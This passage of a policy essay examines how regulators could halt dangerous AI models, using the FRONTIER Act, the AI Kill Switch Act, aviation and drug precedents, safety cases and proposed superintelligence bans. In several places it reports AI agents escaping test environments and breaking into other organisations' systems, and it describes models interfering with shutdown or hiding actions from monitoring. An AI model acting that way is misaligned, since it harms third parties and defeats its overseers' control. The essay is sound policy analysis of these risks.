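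Amodei now wants the government to have a larger role. His November proposals would let it block the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed certain limits without matching safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run the tests. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that an earlier draft bill from Anthropic would have blocked models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That trigger would allow action before any harm occurred, but a company could dispute almost any forecast of what its model might do.

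Some critics think thresholds are too weak a response. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control". A ban would still need a trigger, because someone would have to decide which models are too powerful.

### Tests that become targets

If a measure determines whether a company must stop, the company has a reason to keep its score within the limit instead of making the model safer. OpenAI wants to base the shared thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και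 δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company near a limit could make its model more capable by having it reason for longer, without changing the model's perplexity.

Banks have done something similar by choosing assumptions that make their assets look safer. Regulators responded with a rule that a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 percent of the result from a standard method. Mehta suggests using standard tables to score models, publishing both the company's score and the standard one, and having outside audits. Regulators could also keep some tests secret and replace them regularly, so developers couldn't train models to pass them.

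### Relying on the company's word

None of these measures helps much if the company controls the information. Gomez and colleagues want mandatory reporting because they conclude that the early signs of most AI incidents are visible almost only to developers, who have the least reason to report them. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) suggested linking a developer's financial obligations to how accurately it classifies its models, so that calling a dangerous model safe would cost it money. But someone would first have to discover the misclassification, which might happen only after the model had caused harm.

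Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could check some of what a company reports, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. Where information is missing, a regulator could follow Mehta's practice of assuming the worst within a plausible range. If OpenAI has left California's questions about the 80 incidents unanswered, as the state says, the regulator could treat the incidents as serious and require stricter controls until OpenAI supplied the details, giving the company a reason to answer quickly.

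## Can a regulator stop an activity first and settle the sanction later?

An official who learns that a company is running a dangerous AI model should decide whether to stop the model based on the danger, and whether to punish the company based on how it behaved. The enforcement pyramid links these decisions because suspension is near the top, and a regulator normally gets there only after a company has resisted milder measures.

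A regulator can stop an activity before settling the sanction by issuing an interim suspension, a temporary order made before anyone has decided who was at fault. American authorities have long had such powers over food, mines and aircraft, and two bills introduced in Congress in July 2026 would extend them to AI. But officials have to use the power in time. With the Boeing 737 MAX, they had the power and an alarming estimate of the risk, but they waited until a second aircraft crashed.

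### Halting a cooperative company

In the earlier example, a software error spoiled the weapons test at Marlow Systems, the imaginary developer. Three weeks after launch, an engineer finds the error and Marlow calls the regulator the same day. The regulator orders the model off the market that afternoon. Marlow repairs the test, retrains the model and passes a supervised retest, and sales resume after six weeks.

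Investigators then spend nine months reading Marlow's records and conclude that it made an honest mistake. The regulator sends a warning letter and requires an independent check of future tests. At the monthly risk of one in a thousand assumed earlier, the chance of a catastrophe would have been about 0.9 percent if the regulator had left the model on sale during those nine months.

Another company might lie to the regulator about a model that turns out to be harmless. The company deserves a heavy fine, but nobody gains much if its customers lose the model.

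| | Little danger | Grave danger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Advice or a warning | Immediate suspension, mild sanction |
| Deliberate violation | Severe sanction, but the activity continues | Immediate suspension, severe sanction |

A company may experience a suspension as a punishment. Suppose the six-week suspension that followed Marlow's report of its error cost the company $300 million. If Marlow had kept quiet, with a one in four chance that outsiders would discover the error and the regulator would impose the same suspension, its expected cost would have been $75 million. Reporting is cheaper only if the additional penalty for concealment exceeds $900 million, since 0.25 × ($300 million + $900 million) = $300 million. A regulator can therefore suspend companies that report errors without encouraging secrecy only if it penalizes concealment heavily.

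### What the law allows before a hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government to deprive anyone of property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court has long let the government act before a hearing when the danger is urgent. In 1908, it let Chicago seize food from a warehouse without first hearing from the warehouse when inspectors considered the food rotten. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld orders that immediately stopped dangerous work at surface mines, similar to the imminent-danger orders that inspectors use in underground mines.

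Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have weighed the private interest, the risk of a mistaken decision along with the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest. With a leading AI model, all of these could be large, because the company might lose billions of dollars, the tests are unreliable, and the public might face a catastrophe.

*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) is a useful guide to how much evidence the government needs to suspend someone before a hearing. New York suspended a racehorse trainer, John Barchi, for 15 days after his horse tested positive for a stimulant. The Supreme Court held that the test gave the state enough reason to suspend him before a hearing, although he might later prove his innocence. But the Court found it unconstitutional that the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, because he could have served the whole suspension before anyone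 decided whether he deserved it.

How soon a review must follow a suspension depends on the circumstances. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted a process that could take 90 days to review the suspension of a bank president whom a grand jury had charged with a crime.

It makes sense to require less evidence for a temporary stop than for a punishment. Suppose a 45-day halt would cost a developer and its customers $4 billion and, if the danger is real, would prevent a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The halt is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds $4 billion ÷ $10 trillion, or one in 2,500. A court that required proof that the danger was more likely than not would block this halt even when it was worthwhile, at any chance between one in 2,500 and one in two.

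However, if a regulator stopped models whenever the chance of catastrophe was just above one in 2,500, almost every halt would prove unnecessary. That is a good reason for the law to require an early review and an expiry date for each halt, and for regulators not to treat a halt as evidence of guilt.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. On 7 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault. Boeing began to change the software while other 737 MAXs kept flying.

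An internal FAA analysis in early December estimated that, without a correction, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The House transportation committee later made this analysis central to its investigation. FAA officials believed the instructions to pilots reduced the risk enough to allow time for the new software.

Even under this estimate, another crash in the next few months would have seemed unlikely. Fifteen crashes over 45 years is one every three years, which gives about an 11 percent chance of a crash within 132 days. Officials could have thought the chance lower still, because fewer than 400 of the thousands of aircraft in the forecast were flying yet. The second crash came 132 days after the first, on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people.

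China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European authorities followed on 12 March. The FAA said that day that it had found no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two accidents.

Much of the argument after the first crash concerned blame. Lion Air had maintained the aircraft badly and fitted a faulty sensor, and some people thought better pilots would have recovered. These points mattered for deciding who was liable, but much less for deciding whether to ground the fleet, since other airlines also had sensors that could fail and pilots who could become confused. Boeing was apparently cooperating, which was a reason to wait before punishing it but a poor reason to let the aircraft keep flying.

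Once the FAA grounded the fleet, it did keep the grounding separate from the sanction. It let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software and the FAA approved new pilot training. Prosecutors settled with Boeing in January 2021, after finding that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The $2.5 billion settlement included a criminal fine of about $244 million. The 20-month grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, about 80 times as much as the fine. Lawyers were still arguing over the criminal case in late 2025.

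The FAA could have grounded the aircraft in December 2018 without a finding of fault, but it had no rule for turning its own risk estimate into a decision. If officials had decided in advance how much crash risk to tolerate during a repair, and how to allow for errors in the estimate, they might have acted before the second crash.

### The FRONTIER Act

The more detailed American proposal for AI is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the House of Representatives, which has not yet voted on it. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but could overrule that official.

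A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. Anthropic's draft bill from earlier in 2026 used the same figures for deaths and damage.

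The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, this covers a present risk even if the harm is years away. A court might read the definition more narrowly, because people usually call a danger imminent when the harm is close. Congress should clarify which reading it intends, because the literal one would let the Secretary halt a model much earlier.

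The Secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. It then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must show "adequate evidence", which the bill doesn't define. In federal contracting, where agencies use that standard for temporary suspensions, the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief.

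A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the halt, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings. If the department misses its deadline for deciding after a hearing, it can't issue a final order and the provisional one expires. As in the mining cases, the company would benefit from delay inside the department but not from going to court, since a lawsuit doesn't suspend the order.

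None of this requires the company to have broken a rule. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes separate penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaching duties such as reporting incidents. Even at the maximum rate, the penalty for a single violation would take 900 days to reach the $900 million that Marlow would need to fear before honesty became more profitable. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, or about 6 percent of daily revenue for a company with revenue of $65 billion a year. People who disobey wilfully could also go to prison for up to ten years, which is probably the stronger deterrent.

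Except for constitutional challenges, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire instead, a company might lose 45 days to close competitors without a judge ever considering whether the order was justified. The Secretary couldn't repeat the order on the same facts, but one order could be enough to hurt a company that had annoyed the administration. Review by a judge, perhaps within two weeks, would be a sensible addition.

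But the bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have made it harder to suspend Fable 5 under export controls, although officials could still have given a different reason.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also still a bill, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a similar power. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut down their models, and the Secretary could order them to use it after an incident.

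| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Ground for an order | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit stated |
| Review within the department | Hearing and decision within 30 days of a request | Petition within 48 hours, answer within five days |
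| Review in court | After a final order | On a petition filed within 60 days |

An incident counts, even if nobody is hurt, when a model interferes with a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitoring or pursues a goal its developer did not intend. The last criterion could describe many ordinary malfunctions, so the Secretary would have wide discretion.

The bill separates hazard from blame more explicitly than the FRONTIER Act does. An order must fit the nature and immediacy of the incident, while the size of a fine depends on the company's culpability, past violations, efforts to comply and willingness to report. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring companies to prepare a range of responses, from slowing a model down to switching it off, with the choice among them depending on the danger rather than the company's attitude.

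The process for appeals is weaker. If the Secretary doesn't answer a company's petition within five days, the petition fails. The order has no expiry date, so the company may then have to rely on a court, which can take months.

The bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) has a more basic problem because it excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of unreleased models. The government could argue that a test ends when an agent breaks into someone else's computers, but a company could plausibly reply that the test was still running. Since recent incidents have begun in tests, Congress should clarify whether the exclusion covers such incidents.

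At the start of December 2026, neither bill had become law. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who introduced the Kill Switch Act, wanted the House to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, was rewriting her bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. She had published a summary of the changes but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

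Bills that don't pass by January will have to be introduced again. Democrats will then control both chambers but still face a Republican president. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) identifies bipartisan interest in frontier safety but treats the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

### When a halt comes too late

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire independent verifiers licensed by the government. A verifier who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have up to 72 hours to tell the Secretary. The whole attack on Hugging Face lasted about that long. The early alert in OpenAI's replay of the attack would have given an engineer time to stop it, but perhaps would not have given a verifier time to notify the Secretary.

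The Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident. Both bills are therefore better suited to a persistent danger, such as a seriously flawed model on sale, than to an escape already in progress. In an escape, the company itself has to stop the model. A law could require it to do so whenever certain alarms go off, and let the regulator decide afterwards when the model may run again.

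*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act, objects that the government would hear about harmless warning signs but could act only on large events. This is a little overstated, because the Secretary could act on the risk of a large event before it happened, but the objection has some force. A single escape from a test may be weak evidence of whether a model could kill more than 50 people, and an official who needs to defend her decision at a hearing may prefer to wait for a worse incident. The FAA was cautious in this way after the first crash.

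Stopping an activity is harder once a developer has released a model's weights. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly helped it continue the forbidden activity, and would cover modified versions of the model. But it couldn't retrieve the weights from thousands of other people's computers, so the Secretary would have to act before publication. The bill lets a developer publish its safety report as late as the moment of release, which means the first official notice could come at the same time as the weights. Congress could fix this with little burden by requiring several weeks' notice before anyone publishes the weights of a frontier model.

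A regulator also can't halt a use it doesn't know about. The FRONTIER Act covers models that a company runs only for its own staff, requires large developers to report catastrophic risks from such use, and gives verifiers access to internal records. That is an advantage over a law that applies only to products. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that the market for verifiers will take years to develop. Until then, the Secretary would depend largely on what companies chose to report.

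Mistaken halts would harm customers as well as developers. A hospital might lose a tool while treating patients, or a security team might lose the model it was using to repair software. The regulator can reduce this harm by restricting only the dangerous part of a model, which both bills would permit, or by moving users to an older version. It could also pay compensation when a halt proves unfounded. This would be fairer to honest companies, but the prospect of paying several billion dollars might make officials too timid to act.

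### Making the developer show that a model is safe

With an interim suspension, a company may proceed until the government finds a reason to stop it. Prior approval requires the company to show that the activity is safe enough before it starts. When nobody knows how dangerous the activity is, prior approval therefore shifts the consequences of that uncertainty from the public to the company, which has to wait.

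In 1960, an American company asked the Food and Drug Administration for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, repeatedly found the safety evidence inadequate and asked for more. She did not have to prove that thalidomide was harmful. While the company was still trying to satisfy her, doctors in Europe and Australia discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It had injured thousands of children abroad, but the company never received permission to sell it in the United States.

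The burden of proof could decide many AI cases too. In the earlier testing example, a model that failed one safety test had about a 7 percent chance of being dangerous. If the regulator had to show that the model was more likely than not to be dangerous, the model would stay on sale. If the company had to show that it was at least 99 percent likely to be safe, the model could not be launched without further work. A model that passed the test had only a 0.2 percent chance of being dangerous, so it would meet that 99 percent standard.

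ARI complains that the FRONTIER Act lets developers decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat. Amodei's November proposals come closer to prior approval, and they cover training as well as use. Approval required only before sale would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was using them internally.

Requiring approval for every model would cause much more delay than occasionally halting one. Suppose developers finish 20 large models a year and each review takes 60 days, for a total of 1,200 days of delay. Halting two models a year for 45 days each would cause 90 days of delay. Developers could shorten the reviews' delay by submitting evidence during training, but large companies would find this easier than small ones, and the approval process might protect the large companies from competition.

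Approval does not guarantee safety either. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not understand the change. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the agency's behalf. An AI regulator with few experts could easily become just as dependent on the companies, and its approval might then reassure customers more than it should.

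A government could limit these delays by requiring approval only for steps that no later order can reverse. Publishing a highly capable model's weights is the clearest example. If two of the 20 models were due for publication, reviewing them would take 120 days in total, only a little more than the two halts. Giving a powerful agent unsupervised internet access during internal tests might also qualify, at least until the company has shown that it can detect an escape and stop the agent without waiting for the government. An interim suspension may be enough for a model that runs only on the company's own computers and that the company can reliably switch off.

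## Can sanctions prevent a catastrophe that no rule foresaw?

Sanctions deter companies from breaking rules, so they work best against dangers that somebody foresaw well enough to write a rule about. A developer might obey every rule and still cause a catastrophe because nobody recognised the danger in what it was doing.

Some researchers think a catastrophe that no rule foresaw is the most important danger, and they want governments to halt the most advanced AI development instead of supervising it. Their opponents can point to many industrial disasters in which companies ignored well-known precautions. If those disasters are a good guide to AI, enforcing ordinary rules could prevent much of the danger.

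### Four ways a catastrophe could begin

A company could cause a catastrophe by deliberately breaking a rule, as the imaginary Marlow Systems did when it skipped its weapons test. It could also break a rule through carelessness, for example if an engineer forgot to disconnect a test computer from the internet. A developer that had obeyed every rule could still have an accident. Or the cause could be someone the regulator can't reach, such as a foreign developer or a terrorist using stolen model weights.

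Sanctions directly affect only violations, whether deliberate or careless. They make cheating less profitable and give managers a reason to check their engineers' work. They have little effect on a terrorist abroad, although a regulator can punish a developer whose poor security let him steal a model's weights.

Penalties for breaking rules give a company that already obeys every rule no reason to take further precautions. Liability for harm, which Gabriel Weil favours, can give it one, because a court could make the company pay even if it had broken no rule. But liability can prompt only the precautions that someone at the company thinks of.

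Suppose AI carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. A regulator that prevented every violation would cut that risk to 0.2 percent if violations account for four-fifths of it, but only to 0.8 percent if they account for one-fifth. Nobody has the data to say which share is closer to the truth.

### A developer that obeyed every rule

A larger fine for breaking the rules would not have prevented the Comet crashes of 1954, in which two of the first jet airliners broke up in flight, killing 56 people. Their manufacturer, de Havilland, had tested the cabin at pressures well above what the rules required. Investigators found that repeated pressurisation had weakened the metal until it cracked. De Havilland had tested for this too, but on a section of cabin that earlier high-pressure tests had strengthened, so the result was misleadingly good.

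AI regulators may be in a worse position. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that developers are not on track to make superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks) safe before they build it. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt.

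An automated training process, rather than an engineer, sets the billions of weights that determine a model's behaviour. Nobody can adjust these weights by hand to give the model a particular goal, or be certain how it will act in situations unlike its training. Scher and colleagues conclude that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body".

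If the main danger is one that nobody foresaw, officials can write rules about testing, security and reporting, which people understand fairly well, and still miss it. If the rules address, for example, a tenth of the risk, a developer that obeys all of them is at most 10 percent safer than one that obeys none, and officials learn very little from its clean record.

Experts disagree widely about how hard the problem is, and Scher and colleagues don't fully defend their own view. But compliance isn't evidence of safety if nobody can yet write rules that would make a superintelligence safe, and that weaker claim is much harder to dispute.

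The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more general reason to expect accidents that rule-makers didn't foresee. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island accident, he argued that some systems are so complex that small failures combine in ways their operators can't anticipate or understand at the time. If the parts are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly sets off the next, nobody has time to intervene. Perrow thought that serious accidents in such systems were inevitable, and that extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding complexity.

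Large groups of AI agents seem capable of causing a catastrophe that no rule foresaw. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents at different financial firms could adopt the same strategy without any agreement, because developers trained them on similar data. If they all sold at once, they could destabilise a market even though each firm had followed its own rules.

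Companies can also follow rules on paper while the risk remains. The criminologist Fiona Haines's *Regulatory Failures and Regulatory Solutions* describes how a firm under commercial pressure may maintain a "semblance of compliance" while its staff work to other priorities. A regulator can require procedures and committees, but it can only indirectly influence what people at a site consider normal. Haines expected safety attitudes in the American nuclear industry to change once its plants had to compete with cheaper coal and gas, even if the safety rules stayed the same. A race between AI developers could have a similar effect.

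### Many disasters broke known rules

The best argument against this pessimism is that preventing many disasters would have required no new science. BP kept an outdated vent at Texas City that it had considered replacing. Ventilation and powdered limestone were standard protections in coal mines long before the Upper Big Branch mine explosion. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, American officials overlooked a kind of corrosion that French regulators already knew about. Even Perrow accepted that most accidents come from ordinary failures, not from the complex interactions that interested him most.

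The developers' explanations of the 2026 break-ins sound ordinary too. Meta blamed a testing misconfiguration that gave its model internet access, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, and Anthropic said its models had reached the internet from test environments run by third parties. A routine check might have kept the models off the internet, but a misconfiguration doesn't fully explain why they then broke into other organisations' systems.

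Enforcing known precautions can also help people discover unknown dangers. A regulator needs inspectors, records and incident reports to check whether companies are obeying the rules. All of these can also reveal surprises, as owners' reports did at nuclear plants and test records did at Anthropic.

Still, the record of past disasters probably makes violations look more important than they were. Suppose inspectors could find a serious violation at 80 percent of plants on any given day. Investigators would then find one at about 80 percent of the plants that had accidents, even if violations never caused accidents.

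Mining and aviation also have good rules partly because people learned from earlier disasters what to require. After the Comet crashes, regulators and manufacturers paid far more attention to metal fatigue, so a company that neglected it today would be breaking a rule. AI developers have had much less time to learn such lessons. We should therefore expect rules to cover a smaller share of AI accidents, and a catastrophe might leave nobody a chance to write the missing rule afterwards.

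### Making companies look for their own hazards

A regulator could require companies to find and control dangers that the regulator doesn't know about. The National Academies study of high-hazard industries divides safety rules into four types, by whether they address one hazard or the overall risk and whether they specify actions or results. The table gives an AI example of each.

| | Required action | Required result |
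|---|---|---|
| One hazard | Run a weapons test before launch | Keep dangerous answers below a set rate in a standard test |
| Overall risk | Maintain a system for finding and controlling risks | Cause no catastrophe |

A duty to cause no catastrophe covers every danger, but nobody can prove a breach until the catastrophe has happened. The remaining option is to require firms to maintain a system for finding and controlling risks. According to the National Academies, the usual argument for this requirement is that catastrophic risks can arise from a combination of conditions specific to one firm or site, which a regulator couldn't anticipate.

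Britain adopted a demanding form of regulation, called a safety case, for offshore oil after an explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 and killed 167 people. Haines describes a similar system for chemical plants and refineries in the Australian state of Victoria. The company analyses how a disaster could happen at its site and decides how to control each cause. It must involve its workers, discuss the plan with local residents and put a copy in the local library. It must also convince the regulator that the risk is acceptably low, and the regulator then checks whether the company follows the plan.

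An AI developer could similarly have to explain why an agent wouldn't escape from a test and what would stop it if it did. An official might spot a weak assumption even if she didn't know how to contain the agent. Employees with doubts would also have a formal opportunity to raise them.

But a company can analyse only the hazards it can imagine. If de Havilland had written a safety case for the Comet, it would presumably have included the misleading fatigue test. Haines also reports that safety cases need a lot of money and expertise to work well. Large AI developers could supply both, but a new regulator might struggle to hire enough people who could recognise a persuasive but flawed safety case.

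The evidence that these duties work is thin. The National Academies note that steady attention to risk should make catastrophes less likely, but that this may be impossible to prove because catastrophes are so rare. They found that many claims about the merits of different kinds of rules rest on anecdotes. They also warn that these duties work less well if the regulator can't enforce them or firms lack the capacity to meet them.

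### Punishing a bad judgement

Enforcement staff can easily check whether Marlow ran a test, but they will find it much harder to decide whether the company thought hard enough about its risks. The National Academies observe that broad duties require judgement from enforcement staff and trust in the company. Critics worry that some companies will do the minimum.

Regulators also tend to soften broad duties over time. Reed and colleagues explain that companies ask what a duty means, the regulator issues guidance, and a company that follows it may then only have to fix the problem. Since no management system can prevent every failure, regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated ones. The duty becomes something like "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee. This is sensible for most failures, but if one failure may be catastrophic,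 the regulator needs to prevent even isolated ones.

Punishing bad judgement, like penalising near misses heavily, can discourage companies from looking for problems. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, point out that a company that barely monitors its systems can plausibly claim ignorance.

A regulator doesn't have to excuse an organisation for failing to understand its own AI system. The Dutch tax authority used an automated system that wrongly flagged thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay with a poorly understood AI model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence, because an organisation that chooses to use such a system is responsible for the results. The same principle could apply to a developer that runs a model it doesn't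 understand, though in the Dutch case the harm had already happened.

A regulator could act before harm occurs by punishing conduct that is easier to verify, such as failing to write a safety case or departing from it without permission. It could also punish a company for ignoring a surprise. The EU AI Act already requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to suspend its use when they have reason to think it may pose a risk, and Reed and colleagues consider this duty absolute.

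A developer could have a similar duty to stop whenever a model got past a safeguard or did something dangerous that its engineers couldn't explain. The company would only have to notice the danger, not foresee it. It should face no penalty for an honest, recorded judgement that turned out to be wrong; otherwise its engineers would learn not to write down their doubts. This approach would prevent many accidents that begin with warnings, but not a catastrophe that came without one.

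### Banning superintelligence

Haines remarks that governments rarely consider removing a risk by ending the activity that causes it. Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons because he thought no improvement in management could make them safe enough.

An important advantage of banning superintelligence is that the government doesn't need to foresee how one might cause a catastrophe. Some accidents that could otherwise have happened at a law-abiding developer would then happen only if someone broke the ban, so sanctions could help prevent them. But a ban also stops projects that would have been harmless or very useful.

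In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Later that month, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules and begun reviewing models.

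The ban would depend on severe sanctions. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* lists a "corporate death penalty" for companies and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. This is an extreme form of front-loading, since a first violation would carry a penalty close to the one Ayres and Braithwaite put at the top of their pyramid. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which assumes that people could still control it. To be useful, the department would have to act while a company was still building the system.

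Officials would therefore need to recognise superintelligence in advance, and the sponsors' descriptions of it differ. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the proposal from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, it includes AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Read literally, that might cover models already on sale. The later announcement uses a narrower description, AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A company could argue for months about whether its model fit either description.

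The ban would also need a president willing to enforce it. Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* And an American ban would not bind foreign developers. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

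### Limiting computing power and research

A limit on computing power is easier to check than a ban on superintelligence, because officials don't have to judge how intelligent a model is. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.

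The limit would require extensive inspection. Governments would have to locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips there to check how people were using them.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use 10²² operations to match a model that takes 10²⁴ to train today, and would no longer need approval. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research, although they accept that such bans are normally a bad idea.

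Research is harder to inspect than chips, so inspectors would rely on intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that experts who can advance the field are rare now, but that AI is likely to automate some of their work. Inspectors might then have to examine more software, with fewer people to interview.

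The agreement would also need a response to a country that openly broke it. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and escalate to disrupting the project if those failed. This form of graduated enforcement has the same weakness if the violator moves quickly. Because the agreement would let countries keep their chips, a government that abandoned it might build a superintelligence before others could stop it. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could extend the time it would need to a decade or more, but people would lose much of the AI they already use.
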